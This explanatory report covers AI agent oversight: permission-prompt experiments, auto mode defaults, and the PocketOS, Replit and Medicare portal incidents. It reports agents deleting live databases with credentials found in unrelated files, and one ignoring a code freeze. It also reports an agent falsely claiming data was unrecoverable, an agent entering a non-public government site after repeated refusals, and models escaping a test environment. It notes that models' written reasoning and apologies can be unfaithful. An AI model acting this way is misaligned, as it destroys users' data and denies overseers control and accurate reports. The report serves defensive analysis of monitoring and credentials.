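Rivers found that Air Canada had not taken reasonable care to make sure the chatbot was accurate. He ordered the airline to pay 812.02 Canadian dollars, of which 650.88 was damages and the rest interest and fees.

The ruling is persuasive but has limited authority. Business Law Today notes that it is not a court decision, but still treats the case as a reminder that companies remain liable for their AI tools. Air Canada also defended itself poorly, relying on contract terms it did not submit and giving the tribunal no information about what kind of chatbot it used. A company that could show it tested its chatbot carefully might defend itself better against a negligence claim.

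Air Canada's chatbot only gave information, and employees later refused the refund. Automatic refunds were already common without AI agents. The Pragmatic Engineer describes how Uber Eats customers who report a missing item can get their money back with no person involved. An agent that made the same mistake as the chatbot and could also pay refunds would have sent Moffatt the money. Any dispute would then have been about whether the airline could demand it back, which the tribunal did not have to consider. The airline would also have been less likely to notice the mistake, because Moffatt would have had no reason to complain.

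## Permission prompts: how well people check an agent's actions

A customer service agent passes some requests to a person and settles the rest itself. Coding agents such as Claude Code long asked for permission before running most commands. The value of these prompts depends on what share of harmful actions people catch, even though asking so often looks like the strictest oversight available. That share can't be worked out from records of ordinary use, but Anthropic measured it in an experiment published in August 2026.

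### One dangerous command per session

Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers through a research firm. They worked with Claude Code in an environment set up for the study, and they knew they were being evaluated but not on what. Partway through each session, the researchers replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command, and the firm recorded whether the tester approved it. Approval did no harm because only the displayed text had changed. Anthropic compared the testers' decisions with those of the automated checker in auto mode.

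The testers refused the command in 143 cases, or 13.6%. The checker blocked 937, or 89%.

| | Checker blocked it | Checker allowed it | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Person refused it | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Person approved it | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

With only the person reviewing commands, 910 dangerous ones would have run, compared with 116 with only the checker. With both reviewing, and either able to stop a command, 110 would have run. Adding a person to the checker therefore raises the share of dangerous commands stopped from 89.0% to 89.6%.

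A second reviewer is most useful when it misses different things from the first, but here the testers and the checker mostly missed the same ones. Testers refused 15% of the commands that the checker blocked but only 5% of those it let through, or six of 116. At the 15% rate, they would have caught about 17. Six cases are limited evidence, but a command that looks harmless to the checker may well look harmless to a person too. A company that already has a checker should use 5% as its reviewers' catch rate in the review formula.

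Those few extra catches take a lot of people's time because real prompts are rarely dangerous. If one in 1,000 were, people would have to answer about 175,000 prompts to stop one command that the checker had missed. At five seconds each, that would take more than 240 hours. That much time might be worth spending to protect a customer database, but not a folder of drafts.

All this assumes that a block is final. If the checker referred suspicious commands to the user instead of blocking them, and users answered as the testers did, 800 of the 937 commands it caught would still run. Users who see a prompt only when something looks wrong would probably read it more carefully, though how much more is uncertain. Claude Code returns to manual prompts after three blocks in a row or twenty in a session, so the sessions with the most blocks can end up being checked by the user, who is the less reliable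 reviewer.

### Fatigue is only part of the problem

Testers stopped about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts, while the checker's rate stayed flat. In March, Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* (2026) had already described "approval fatigue", in which people who repeatedly click "approve" stop paying close attention. The drop fits that description, although the testers who got through 50 prompts may also have been faster and less careful than the rest.

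Even people who had just started caught only 17% of the dangerous commands, so shorter sessions and fewer prompts would not be enough.

Permission prompts often don't show people what they are approving. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) reviewed 290 reports of agents mishandling files and found that problems with user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80, users had switched on automatic approval. In 31, the prompt was uninformative, typically because it showed a command but not its effect on the files. A short command to run a script looks routine, but approving it permits everything in the script. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026), a survey of approval designs, notes that technical users can judge the raw text of a command but other users typically can't. Some products show even less, asking only "Allow this action?" An accounts clerk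 can't properly review an action from either kind of prompt.

Developers who carefully review their agents' code don't seem to be much more careful when approving their agents' actions. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (Wu, Wermke and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 203 developers who use coding agents. Of those who carefully reviewed most or all of the code their agents wrote, 61% often approved at least one type of action without a close look, compared with 67% of the other developers. The difference could be due to chance. The actions included reading passwords, changing live systems and running destructive commands.

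Developers who knew the risks didn't report more careful review either. Of those who had heard of security or privacy problems with agents, 70% often approved some type of action without close review, compared with 43% of those who hadn't. Developers of systems whose failure could injure people also reported doing this more often than other developers. The survey can't show why, and approving a familiar, low-risk action without close review can be sensible. Still, a manager who responds to an incident by briefing developers and reminding them to read the prompts has little reason to expect them to catch a larger share of problems.

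### Asking fewer and larger questions

Claude Code users approved 93% of permission prompts according to Anthropic's March article, and 97% according to its August article. A high approval rate, like a low override rate, proves little by itself, but comparing it with how users respond to plans is more revealing. Anthropic found that users reject 39% of the plans the agent submits for approval before starting work.

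People seem to engage with questions about what they want done, even if they click through questions about how to do it. Developers in Wu and colleagues' survey gave similar reasons for interrupting an agent: it had misunderstood the task (65%), chosen a wrong or overcomplicated approach (54%) or changed more than they had requested (51%). Only 34% had stepped in because of a risky or destructive command. Users know better than any checker what the task was, but that doesn't help them much in working out what a line of code will delete.

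People can also read only so much. *How employment is changing at Anthropic* (Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues, 2026) reports that even non-technical staff there would need half their working week to read everything their agents produce.

An organisation could therefore leave routine single actions to software and save people's attention for the goal, the scope and any action that can't be undone. The invoice assistant, for example, could show the clerk one payment run instead of 41 separate prompts. It could give the total and flag three suppliers to check, two because they are new and one because its bank details have changed since last month.

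The 39% doesn't prove that this would work. People often reject a plan because they want the task done another way, not because they have spotted a problem, and Anthropic planted the dangerous commands in its experiment only in single prompts, never in plans. Users who ask for a plan may also be the ones who want to check it. An agent can depart from a plan after approval, so the software has to hold it to the agreed limits. When people approve whole plans, one careless click releases 41 payments. Cigna's doctors also had larger items to approve, and they signed them in batches.

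A larger question also gives the agent more room to influence the answer. Anthropic's *How AI agents shape experts’ judgment calls* (2026) reports a randomised trial of something close to automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without checking it enough. Fifty professional analysts used Claude Code to assess an advisory programme for a fictional farming cooperative. They had to make several decisions on which experts could reasonably differ, such as whether to measure crop yield per hectare or per dollar of costs. For each decision, a coin flip determined which option the agent would favour, and nobody told the analysts. They went with the agent's option 86% of the time, compared with about half the time if it had had no influence.

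Both options were defensible, so the analysts who followed the agent weren't making mistakes, and the trial can't show how often people catch an agent's errors. It was also small, and KIberblick's *Fachleute folgen dem Agenten, ohne es zu merken* (2026) points out that the researchers registered their analysis plan only after the first 17 participants had started. But the effect is large. Turner's *AI advice and expert judgment* (2026) also notes that over three quarters of the analysts repeated the agent's arguments when explaining their choices, while only 15% mentioned the AI.

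Asking staff how much they relied on an agent is therefore a poor way to measure their reliance. For the few decisions that matter most, reviewers can write down their own choice before reading the agent's proposal. Turner suggests having the agent state each choice it made and explain why a competent analyst might choose differently.

### How far to trust the 13.6%

Anthropic sells Claude Code and published the experiment to justify a change to it. The same article reports that teams in auto mode ship about 25% more code changes, so the company has a commercial reason to want fewer prompts. Bias alone seems unlikely to explain a gap as wide as 13.6% against 89%, but the article doesn't report how often auto mode wrongly blocked harmless commands. Buyers need that figure because a checker that blocked every command would score 100%. The closest figure comes from one customer, the payroll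 company Gusto, where about 10% of sessions included a block, and some of those blocks will have been right.

The testers weren't protecting their own systems, which may have made them careless, but they also knew they were being evaluated, which may have made them more careful. Anthropic's data from real use are consistent with the experiment. Among sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged, 6.3% of those with manual approval contained serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly asked for, compared with 2.4% of those in auto mode. "Serious" here means at least as bad as deleting rows from a live database. This evidence is weaker than the experiment because it covers only flagged sessions, a model did the grading, and users who prefer manual approval may do riskier work.

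The experiment also covered only programming. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Yan (2026) tested 113 people from outside the software industry on everyday tasks. Each supervised an assistant through a simulated day of 18 actions, seven of which went beyond what the user had asked for, such as buying a $25 airport lounge pass or reading private messages. Participants worked under one of three arrangements.

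| Arrangement | Unrequested actions blocked | Average prompts per person |
|---|---|---|
| The person approves every action | 59.6% | 18 |
| A model allows some actions and asks the person about the rest | 53.9% | 10 |
| The person sets rules in advance: allow, ask or never | About 40% | 10.9 |

People in this study did far better than Anthropic's testers. They may have done better because the prompts were in plain language, the whole study took about 11 minutes, or more than a third of the actions deserved a refusal, all of which gave them good reason to keep reading. Under the best arrangement, participants still let through four in ten unrequested actions.

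In the second arrangement, the model prompted people for permission for all seven unrequested actions, but people approved 46% of them. The third arrangement failed in much the same way. Participants chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, which postponed the decision, and people approved 133 of the 148 unrequested actions that went through. People reported feeling in control under all three arrangements, so that feeling is not evidence of protection.

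Independent commentators have mostly accepted Anthropic's main point. The software developer Willison (2026) agrees that confirmation fatigue is real and that auto mode is better than constantly asking people for approval. He also notes that the checker missed 11% of the dangerous commands, and he wants more independent confirmation of the company's security claims. He prefers to run agents without access to data or tools that could do harm. These limits don't depend on anyone's attention, so they work just as well after hundreds of prompts.

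### When the supplier changes the default

Auto mode went from an option to the default in less than a year. Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code* introduced it in March 2026 as a preview that users had to switch on. In August it became the default for new sessions on three plans. On 22 October, Anthropic announced that auto mode would become the default in most Claude apps on the Pro, Max and Team plans the following week. Administrators of Enterprise accounts would get an email before the change reached them. In early December, Anthropic's *Choose a permission mode* described auto mode as the built-in starting mode for terminal and VS Code sessions in recent versions of Claude Code. Earlier versions had limited this to certain plans.

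The October step reaches people who don't write software, but the figures Anthropic published in August are about Claude Code. Although the company says it used what it learned to strengthen auto mode across its products, the 89% catch rate is for dangerous commands in a coding environment and can't be assumed to apply to emails to customers or edits to a personnel file.

Suppose a company on the Team plan wrote in its June security policy that "staff approve every command an agent runs". Its administrator had set no default, and most of the staff had never opened the settings. From 14 August, those employees' new sessions started in auto mode, so the policy was no longer true even though nobody at the company had changed anything. *Auto mode becomes the default in Claude Code* (Vonk, 2026) points out that a default also applies to everyone who never thought about it. An auditor reading the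 policy in September would have believed that staff still approved every command, when most sessions no longer had that check.

The change also means that people check the agent less often. Anthropic's *Running auto mode in production* reports that Claude works nine times longer between interruptions than under the previous default. That may be reasonable, given how little people caught when they were interrupted, but the company using Claude should make that choice knowingly. Somebody there has to read the supplier's notices, and after each major update it helps to open a new session on an ordinary employee's account and see which mode it starts in. The company should record that mode in the inventory entry.

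### What administrators can fix themselves

Administrators of Claude Code can take most of these choices out of the hands of both the supplier and individual staff. Through central settings, which Anthropic calls managed settings, they can:

- set one starting mode for the whole organisation, or turn auto mode off
- turn off the mode that skips permission checks
- block particular actions outright, before the checker even sees them, in a way that users can't override
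- mark particular actions "ask", so that no mode approves them automatically
- make the software ignore permission rules that users have written for themselves
- run an audit script after every file edit

Turning auto mode off doesn't necessarily mean that a person will check the agent's commands. By June 2026, nearly half of active users of Claude Code's command-line version had written a rule that lets some commands run without a prompt, and many of these rules covered practically any command. Auto mode suspends the broadest rules, but they apply again as soon as the user leaves it. An administrator who turns off the automatic checker therefore has to change the users' rules too, or the commands those rules allow may run without review by either the checker or a person.

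Central rules also even out differences between people. Wu and colleagues asked developers how much freedom they gave their agents in 11 kinds of work. Differences between developers explained about 28% of the variation, and differences between kinds of work only 2%. Without central rules, then, oversight depends more on the developer than on what the agent is doing. Wu and colleagues advise teams to agree on which actions need approval and which may proceed freely, and to review what agents did as well as the code they produced. Only 20% of the developers kept or audited a log of agent actions.

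Anthropic still recommends that users review Claude's actions for high-stakes changes to production infrastructure (the live systems that a business runs on). Its documentation also lists manual approval as the best mode for "sensitive work, unfamiliar code". Organisations can follow the first recommendation by setting an "ask" rule on the tools that touch live systems. Such prompts are rare, so the reviewer has time to read them. The prompt should state in plain words what will change and whether anyone can undo it.

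An organisation that relies on permission prompts can test them the way Anthropic did. Over a few months, it inserts 30 fake prompts, each describing an obviously wrong action that can't actually run, and counts how many its reviewers reject. Staff should know that tests happen, but not when. If reviewers reject four of the 30, their true catch rate could be anywhere from about 4% to 31%. That range is wide, but it rules out the 80% that the organisation may have assumed.

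## A deleted company database: what an agent could do and whether anyone could explain it

On Friday 24 April 2026, a coding agent deleted the live database of PocketOS, a small company whose software car rental firms use for reservations, payments and customer records. The agent was Anysphere's coding tool Cursor, running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. The database was hosted by a company called Railway.

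Press reports mixed up some of these roles. For example, *'Rogue' AI agent went haywire at tech company* (Leib, 2026) calls Cursor a Railway product. The best sources are *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data*, a long post on X by the founder, Crane, the next day, and Railway's statements. Days later, Tom's Hardware had still seen no statement from Cursor or Anthropic about their part in the incident (*Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database*, 2026).

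### From a routine task to a deletion

Crane describes the following sequence:

1. The agent was working on a routine task in PocketOS's staging environment, where the company tests changes before customers see them.
2. It ran into a credential mismatch.
3. It looked for a token, a kind of credential, and found one in a file that had nothing to do with the task.
4. It used the token to send Railway a single command to delete a volume, the storage space that holds a database.
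5. Railway's software deleted the volume without asking for confirmation. The volume held PocketOS's live data.

The deletion took nine seconds. Crane had created the token so that PocketOS could add and remove web addresses for its services, and he didn't know it could also delete data.

In *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, Railway engineer Abdelwahab confirms that the token had access to the whole account, the broadest access Railway offers. Crane had written that every Railway token has full power. Abdelwahab replies that narrower tokens existed, but concedes that Railway didn't make the choice obvious and that the easiest way to create a token gave it too much access.

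Each has a point. Railway's *Public API* lists tokens for a whole account, for one workspace and for a single environment, such as staging. These limit where the holder can act, but none restricts the holder to managing web addresses. A narrower token could have protected the live data from an agent working in staging, but Crane apparently had no simple way to create one that allowed only the job he needed done.

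Railway's chief executive, Jake Cooper, said a customer's AI had been "granted" a token with full permissions. Crane told critics, "Didn't give it access, it found it", according to Information Age. The distinction matters little to an overseer, because an agent that can read a file can use any credential stored in it. An inventory of only the credentials people had deliberately given the agent would have missed this one.

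### Two days without the data

Railway had documented that wiping a volume also deletes its backups, but Crane learned this only afterwards. The newest backup he could find was three months old. On Saturday morning, customers arrived to collect rental cars, and the firms had no record of those customers. Crane spent the day helping the firms rebuild their bookings from payment histories, calendars and confirmation emails.

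Railway also keeps "disaster backups" at another site, and it recovered the data on Sunday. Cooper told ABC News that the recovery took 30 minutes once he and Crane were in contact, but about two days had passed by then. Abdelwahab reports that PocketOS got everything back, and that the deletion had made its ordinary backups look unavailable.

Railway already gave anyone who deleted a volume through its website 48 hours to undo it. The agent sent its command through the API, which other software uses to send requests to Railway, and that deletion was immediate. Railway staff knew about the difference. After another customer lost a volume on 13 April, an employee explained in *Postgress volume lost* (2026), a thread on Railway's support forum, that this command deletes permanently and that the 48 hours apply only to the website.

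Abdelwahab announced that the API now has the same 48-hour delay. But in June a customer who asked for help after deleting a whole project from the command line was told that command-line and API deletions are immediate and permanent (whoszsubham, 2026, *Accidentally deleted production project + Postgres*). The reply may have been out of date, or the April change may not cover whole projects. The customer was also told that the data was probably unrecoverable because no backups had been configured, although Abdelwahab had written that Railway keeps disaster backups for everyone. Other customers therefore can't count on a rescue like PocketOS's. They can test the delay by deleting an empty volume.

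### Replit's agent and the code freeze

A similar incident had occurred nine months earlier. In July 2025, the investor Jason Lemkin was building an application for SaaStr, his community for software businesses, by telling an agent on the Replit platform what he wanted. He had declared a freeze, which meant the agent was to change nothing, and by SaaStr's count he had warned it eleven times in capital letters. On the ninth day he discovered that the agent had deleted the live records of 1,206 executives and more than 1,190 companies.

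The freeze existed only as text in the conversation. According to SaaStr, Replit gave users no way to enforce one. The test and live versions of the application also shared one database, which Lemkin hadn't realised.

The agent then told Lemkin that it had destroyed all versions of the database and that a rollback, which returns a project to an earlier state, would not work. That was wrong, and he recovered the data. The Stack points out that Replit's quick-start guide already said a rollback reverses database changes. SaaStr adds that the agent had no access to Replit's internal documentation on the subject. A user who believed the agent might have given up on recoverable data.

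The Stack also notes that Lemkin didn't publish his full prompts or the whole sequence of events, and that "production" overstates what was a quickly built test project. But Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, confirmed that the agent had deleted live data and said this was "unacceptable and should never be possible" (Fortune, 2025).

### Why the written rules failed

An instruction such as "do not touch production" works only if its author foresees the dangerous action and the model follows the instruction. In each incident, one of these conditions was not met.

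In the text it produced afterwards, the PocketOS agent quoted a rule against running "destructive/irreversible git commands" unless the user asks for them. Git is a tool for tracking versions of code. The deletion was a request to Railway, so the rule's wording didn't strictly cover it, though its author's intent was clear. Lemkin's freeze did cover every change, but his agent made changes anyway.

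A limit on the agent's permissions would not have depended on the model behaving correctly. If the agent had only been able to reach a token for the staging environment, Railway would have refused its request to delete the live volume. Even if the agent had misread the task in the same way, the rental firms would not have noticed.

Replit now enforces the instruction through access permissions. According to its current documentation, the agent cannot modify the live database and views its data through a read-only copy. But when a user publishes a new version, any structural changes the agent made to the test database, such as removing a table, carry over to the live one. Replit flags changes that could remove data and waits for the user's approval, so protecting the live data then depends on the user reading the prompt.

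Crane didn't say in the post whether Cursor was set to ask for approval before running commands. An approval request might not have helped much, because the command contained the word "volumeDelete" and a string of letters and numbers identifying the volume, but nothing to show that the volume held live data.

### Measures that would have changed the outcome

| Measure | PocketOS | Replit |
|---|---|---|
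| Narrow credentials | A token for staging alone could not have deleted the live volume | Without write access to the live data, the agent could not have wiped it |
| Separate test and live systems | PocketOS had them, but one token opened both | Separation would have confined the damage to test data |
| Delayed deletion | Crane could have undone the deletion on Friday | A delay on removing whole databases may not have helped if the agent only deleted records inside one |
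| Backups out of the agent's reach | PocketOS could have restored recent data itself | The rollback worked once Lemkin tried it |

Narrow credentials are the best place to start because they prevent the deletion, while a delay or a backup only helps repair it. They also determine whether separating environments works, as PocketOS's staging environment shows. A manager without technical training can ask the engineers, "What is the worst thing an agent could delete if it used every credential on this computer?" Someone has to search the files the agent can read to answer this, then cancel the tokens nobody needs and replace the rest with narrower ones.

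A delay helps only if somebody notices the deletion in time. PocketOS noticed at once because its customers depended on the data every day, but a database used only for annual accounts could be gone for weeks before anyone noticed.

Railway's *Back Up and Restore Postgres* still warns that wiping a volume deletes the backups attached to it. Only exported copies kept elsewhere survive the deletion of a volume or project. The guide suggests storing them in a separate Railway storage area or with another provider. Another provider is safer against this risk, because an agent with an account-wide token can do anything the token's owner can, presumably including deleting other storage in the same account. The second provider's credential also has to be kept where the agent can't read it.

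Railway recommends practising a restore and recording how long it took and how old the copy was. With a daily copy, PocketOS would have lost at most a day of bookings. Crane had not run such a drill, so he learned only when he needed a backup that his newest usable copy was three months old.

Crane also wants suppliers to require a confirmation that an agent can't complete on its own. One of his suggestions, typing the volume's name, wouldn't achieve this because an agent can type it too. Another, a text message to somebody's phone, would work as long as the agent can't read the messages.

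### The apologies

Crane asked the agent why it had deleted the database. It replied that it had guessed the deletion would affect only staging, had not checked, and had violated every principle it was given. Crane called this a confession and "the agent on the record, in writing". Tom's Hardware's *AI coding platform goes rogue during code freeze* quotes a similar statement from Replit's agent, that it "panicked instead of thinking", and reports that the agent rated the incident 95 out of 100 on a scale of data catastrophes. News reports repeated both statements as though they explained what had happened.

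The agent's stated reasons are weak evidence of why it ran the delete command. A language model generates a reply that fits the text it is given. When Crane asked his question, that text could include the earlier messages and tool calls, but not a record of the computation that led to the command. The model could produce a plausible reason from this material, much as a colleague could after reading the same log.

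The wording of a question also influences the reply. Lemkin asked whether the agent had deleted the database "without permission during a code and action freeze". That wording already implied that the agent was at fault, so an apology was the natural reply. Live Science's *'I violated every principle I was given'* likewise notes that agents can produce text that appeases the user.

The Replit agent's statement about the rollback was false, which is a reason to be cautious about its statement about panic. The same model generated both in the same way, but Lemkin could test only the one about the rollback.

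The PocketOS agent wrote in its apology that nobody had asked it to delete anything and that it hadn't read Railway's documentation. Investigators could check both statements against a complete log, but they couldn't tell from the log whether the model had "guessed".

Researchers have also tested whether the reasoning a model writes out before it answers reflects what actually drove the answer. In a common test, they add a hint to a question, see whether it changes the answer, and then check whether the written reasoning mentions it. *Lie to Me* (2026) describes an experiment by Cornish and Rogers with 445 logic puzzles, in which the model DeepSeek-R1 acknowledged harmful hints 94.6% of the time but reported fewer than 2% of helpful ones. Anyone who had tested only harmful hints would have concluded that the model almost always disclosed the hints that influenced it.

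In another kind of test, researchers cut the written reasoning short or insert mistakes into it. If the answer stays the same, it probably didn't depend on that reasoning. *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (2025) used standard test questions without planted hints and still found reasoning that didn't match how the model reached its answers. Models trained to reason at length did better, but not perfectly.

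These experiments used puzzles and test questions, and newer models may give more accurate accounts. But the experiments examined text written before the answer, which could have influenced it, whereas an apology comes after the action and can't have caused it. Any logged text that the model wrote just before the delete command is better evidence than anything it wrote when asked later, though it may still leave out what mattered most.

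### What logs can establish

A complete log of the PocketOS deletion would show the preceding error, the file where the agent found the token, the command it sent with that token, and whether anyone had asked for a deletion. Crane published the command and the apology but not the full session, so outsiders can't check the sequence he describes. His statement that the agent was trying to fix the credential mismatch matches the apology and may partly come from it.

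The hosting company's records aren't enough. Abdelwahab explains that Railway's software treated the request like any other command sent with a valid token, whether by a person or an automated script. If an engineer, a script and an agent share one token, the records show the same identity for all three. Each agent should therefore have its own credential. Somebody also has to read the agent's log, which should be stored where the agent can't alter or delete it.

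### Three levels of explanation

When a customer or a manager asks staff to explain what an agent did, they may be asking any of three questions.

| Question | Answer for PocketOS | Evidence needed | Possible today? |
|---|---|---|---|
| What happened? | The agent used an account-wide token to delete the volume that held the live data | Logs from the agent and the hosting company | Yes, if the logs are complete |
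| Why was the system able to do it? | The agent could read the token, the token covered live data, and Railway deleted the volume at once | Credentials, settings and supplier documentation as they were that day | Yes, if somebody kept a record |
| Why did the model choose it? | Nobody has established this | Reasoning logged before the action, and repeated trials | Only in part |

Answering the second question requires dated records because suppliers change their products. Railway announced its new delay within days, so an investigator who read only the May documentation could have wrongly concluded that Crane had 48 hours to undo the deletion.

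For the third question, engineers can run the same task many times in a sealed-off copy, changing one thing at a time. Suppose the agent deletes the volume in eight of 50 runs, but in none of 50 when the error message adds "ask an administrator to fix this". The added sentence clearly affects what the agent does, and the company can use that finding. But it doesn't explain why the agent deleted the volume in April, particularly if the model or Cursor has changed since.

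PocketOS could have given an honest answer like this to a rental firm that asked for an explanation: "Our coding agent deleted the live database on Friday. It found a token that gave it far more access than we realised, and our hosting company's system deleted the data immediately. We don't know why the model did this. We have cancelled the token and are checking what our other tokens can do."

With a shorter explanation, such as "the AI panicked", the firm still wouldn't know whether the token worked. That explanation also wouldn't satisfy someone with a legal right to one, such as an applicant who was refused credit.

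## The Medicare portal: records nobody read and a warning that arrived late

PocketOS found out about its deleted database immediately because its customers needed the data. When an OpenAI agent entered a non-public part of an Australian government website in June 2026, everything kept working, and the government did not hear of it until September.

The website is the Medicare Statistics Reporting Service, which provides figures on Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. Services Australia, the agency responsible for Medicare, runs the site. On 23 November a minister gave parliament almost 100 pages of emails and text messages about the incident. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) arranges them into a timeline.

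### Ninety-two days to reach the prime minister's office

OpenAI had asked the agent to research medical spending. The agent ran on an internal model without the usual safeguards of OpenAI's public models. According to OpenAI's account, summarised in Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI's agent got into a Medicare portal in June* (2026), the agent was looking for spending per person on medicines for skin conditions in the state of Victoria and had trouble finding the figures. It tried and failed to get non-public data from the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare, then turned to the Medicare portal.

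| Date (Australian Eastern time) | Event | Days since entry |
|---|---|---|
| 19 June | The agent enters the portal at around 4 to 5 am | 0 |
| 12 August | OpenAI's security team has documented the incident by this date | 54 |
| 10 September | OpenAI emails a public Services Australia inbox at 2.42 am | 83 |
| 11 September | Services Australia's cyber security staff find the email at 2.12 pm | 84 |
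| 15 September | Staff confirm the weakness in the portal and notify the Australian Signals Directorate | 88 |
| 19 September | The prime minister's office learns of the incident | 92 |
| 22 September | Services Australia first contacts OpenAI for details | 95 |
| 24 September | The prime minister, Anthony Albanese, tells the public | 97 |

Some reports date the entry to 18 June because it was still the 18th in the United States. Bot Mutiny cites the Guardian for the date of Services Australia's first contact with OpenAI.

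The public mailbox that Albanese criticised OpenAI for using accounts for little of the 92 days it took his office to learn what OpenAI's agent had done. OpenAI took up to 54 days to notice and at least 29 more to tell the government. It then took nine days for the news to reach his office from elsewhere in the government.

### What the agent read and wrote

In *Press conference* (2026), Australian Prime Minister Albanese described the portal's contents as non-sensitive statistics, such as those on spending. The agent retrieved public and non-public files, including parts of the site's internal program files and settings. OpenAI told Services Australia it had found no evidence that the agent had seen patient records or personal information, deleted data or kept a way back in. The government also believes that no personal details were exposed.

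The agent also wrote to the server. OpenAI's email mentioned one small test file, while Albanese spoke of "files". The Record, a news site that examined archived versions of the portal, suggested that the files may have been chart images, which the portal generates when a visitor requests a chart.

OpenAI's two accounts differ on whether the agent accessed credentials. In its first email, OpenAI reported no evidence that it had. According to Bot Mutiny, OpenAI's public apology of 28 September, *How we will do better for Australia* (2026), lists credentials among the things the agent retrieved. Services Australia would need to replace any exposed password or key, and the first email gave it no reason to.

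Outsiders can't settle these points without the agent's logs, which neither OpenAI nor the government had published as of early October. Ciaran Martin, a former head of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, told The Record it was unclear whether the incident counted as a hack, but he spoke before OpenAI gave its fuller account.

### A log without an alert

OpenAI found the agent's actions in August, in records it already had. It searched "billions of agent evaluation and training runs" only after a separate incident in July, when OpenAI models escaped a test environment and reached Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models.

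There were too many records for people to read. According to Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry* (2026), OpenAI was spending more than US$500,000 a day on the search by late September, using AI models and about 7,000 specialised processors to process about 50,000 terabytes of data. An alert set up beforehand costs far less and can arrive while the agent is still running.

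The agent did several things that could have set off an alert. It kept trying other routes after repeated refusals, and it wrote to a server that belonged to someone else. Software can detect such actions without establishing why the model took them, which a log often can't show. An alert about the failed attempts at the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare might have kept the agent out of the Medicare portal, but only if the software had also paused the agent until someone checked what it was doing.

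Ax Sharma of Manifold Security argues that if a laboratory as well resourced as OpenAI can't see such behaviour in real time, other organisations should assume they can't either without dedicated monitoring (quoted in Coker, 2026, *OpenAI Agent Hacks Australian Medicare Portal*). As a security vendor, Manifold has an interest in that conclusion, but the timeline supports it.

Services Australia's own monitoring doesn't seem to have detected the agent either. Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, agreed at a parliamentary hearing on 6 October that the breach "might not have been discovered" without OpenAI's email.

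### Alerts that reach a person

An organisation with a few agents can start from its inventory and choose the actions that somebody should hear about. For the invoice assistant, the list might look like this:

| Action | What the software does | Who reads the alert | Time limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Requests a change to a supplier's bank details | Holds the change | Finance manager | Before the next payment run |
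| Uses a credential missing from its inventory entry | Stops the agent | Security officer on duty | 15 minutes |
| Writes to a system outside the company | Stops the agent | Security officer on duty | 15 minutes |
| Meets three refusals in a row from one system | Pauses the task | Whoever set the agent up | Same day |

The alert rules have to be narrow enough for people to keep up. Suppose a company's agents make 20,000 tool calls a day and other systems refuse 2% of them, mostly for ordinary reasons such as a mistyped file name. Alerting on every refusal would produce 400 alerts a day, which would take 20 hours to read at three minutes each. If the rule instead requires three refusals in a row, and that happens only ten times a day, the reading takes half an hour.

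Each alert should go to a named person, and to a deputy if that person doesn't respond within the time limit. When alerts go to a shared mailbox, people tend to assume that a colleague has dealt with them. Alerts can stop working without anyone noticing, so somebody should set off a test alert each month and time the response.

Alerts, like other fixed rules, miss what their author didn't foresee, so someone who knows the work should also read a few randomly chosen sessions from start to finish each week. When an incident reveals a new kind of behaviour, the organisation should search its older logs for the same thing, as OpenAI did after the Hugging Face breach. This works only if the logs still exist. A company that deletes them after 30 days could not have found out in mid-August what its agent did on 19 June.

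### An email to a public inbox

OpenAI emailed an address that Services Australia provides for cyber security tip-offs from the public, and described a "security vulnerability". It was also reporting that its own agent had already got into the website, which was more urgent. The address and wording would have been reasonable if OpenAI had been reporting only a weakness in the site.

Services Australia treated the email as a report of a possible vulnerability. Its staff found the email on Friday afternoon, began checking the weakness on Monday and confirmed it on Tuesday. OpenAI had offered a briefing and supporting evidence, so a phone call on Friday might have saved days, but the agency did not ask OpenAI for details until 12 days after the email arrived.

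A daily check should find any message within 24 hours, but this one waited 35 and a half. Services Australia also has a cyber security centre that is staffed around the clock, and its analysts were working on the case by Monday night. The agency could have sent messages from the public inbox straight to them.

How an organisation classifies an event can determine who is told about it. In another case, OpenAI's agents wrote roughly 18,000 posts to a dormant German-language wiki. According to The Next Web's *OpenAI confirms the wiki incident and promises a disclosure framework within weeks*, OpenAI treated this as misalignment, meaning that a model did something its users didn't intend, whereas the Hugging Face breach went through a standard security response. A company that classifies such events as research matters may have no rule for telling the owner of the affected system. It would be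 safer to treat any unauthorised access to someone else's system as a security incident, whatever the agent was trying to do.

Kwon told the inquiry that OpenAI delayed because it "wanted to understand more of the facts", and that it had learned it is "better to inform even with partial information". Waiting can be reasonable, since vague warnings waste the recipient's time and OpenAI has now notified more than 100 organisations worldwide. But OpenAI waited at least four weeks, and its message still made a claim about credentials that it later had to contradict. Anyone else could have found the same weakness during that time.

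A useful first message could have been short:

"On 19 June an AI agent we were testing read non-public files on your Medicare statistics site and wrote at least one file to the server. We don't yet know whether it saw passwords or keys, so please treat them as exposed. Please keep all your logs from that date. The person leading our investigation will answer the number below at any hour. We will write again by 5 pm tomorrow, even if we have nothing new."

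A warning should go to somebody the sender already knows how to reach. Contact between senior leaders doesn't guarantee that a warning is passed on. Richard Marles, then acting prime minister, met OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, earlier in September and said that Altman didn't mention the incident. Organisations that depend on each other's systems can exchange the names and numbers of their security staff in advance, then send a test message twice a year and time the reply.

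### The government's review

On 24 September, Albanese announced a taskforce led by his own department, PM&C. It included Services Australia and the Australian Signals Directorate, so both agencies helped review a response they had taken part in.

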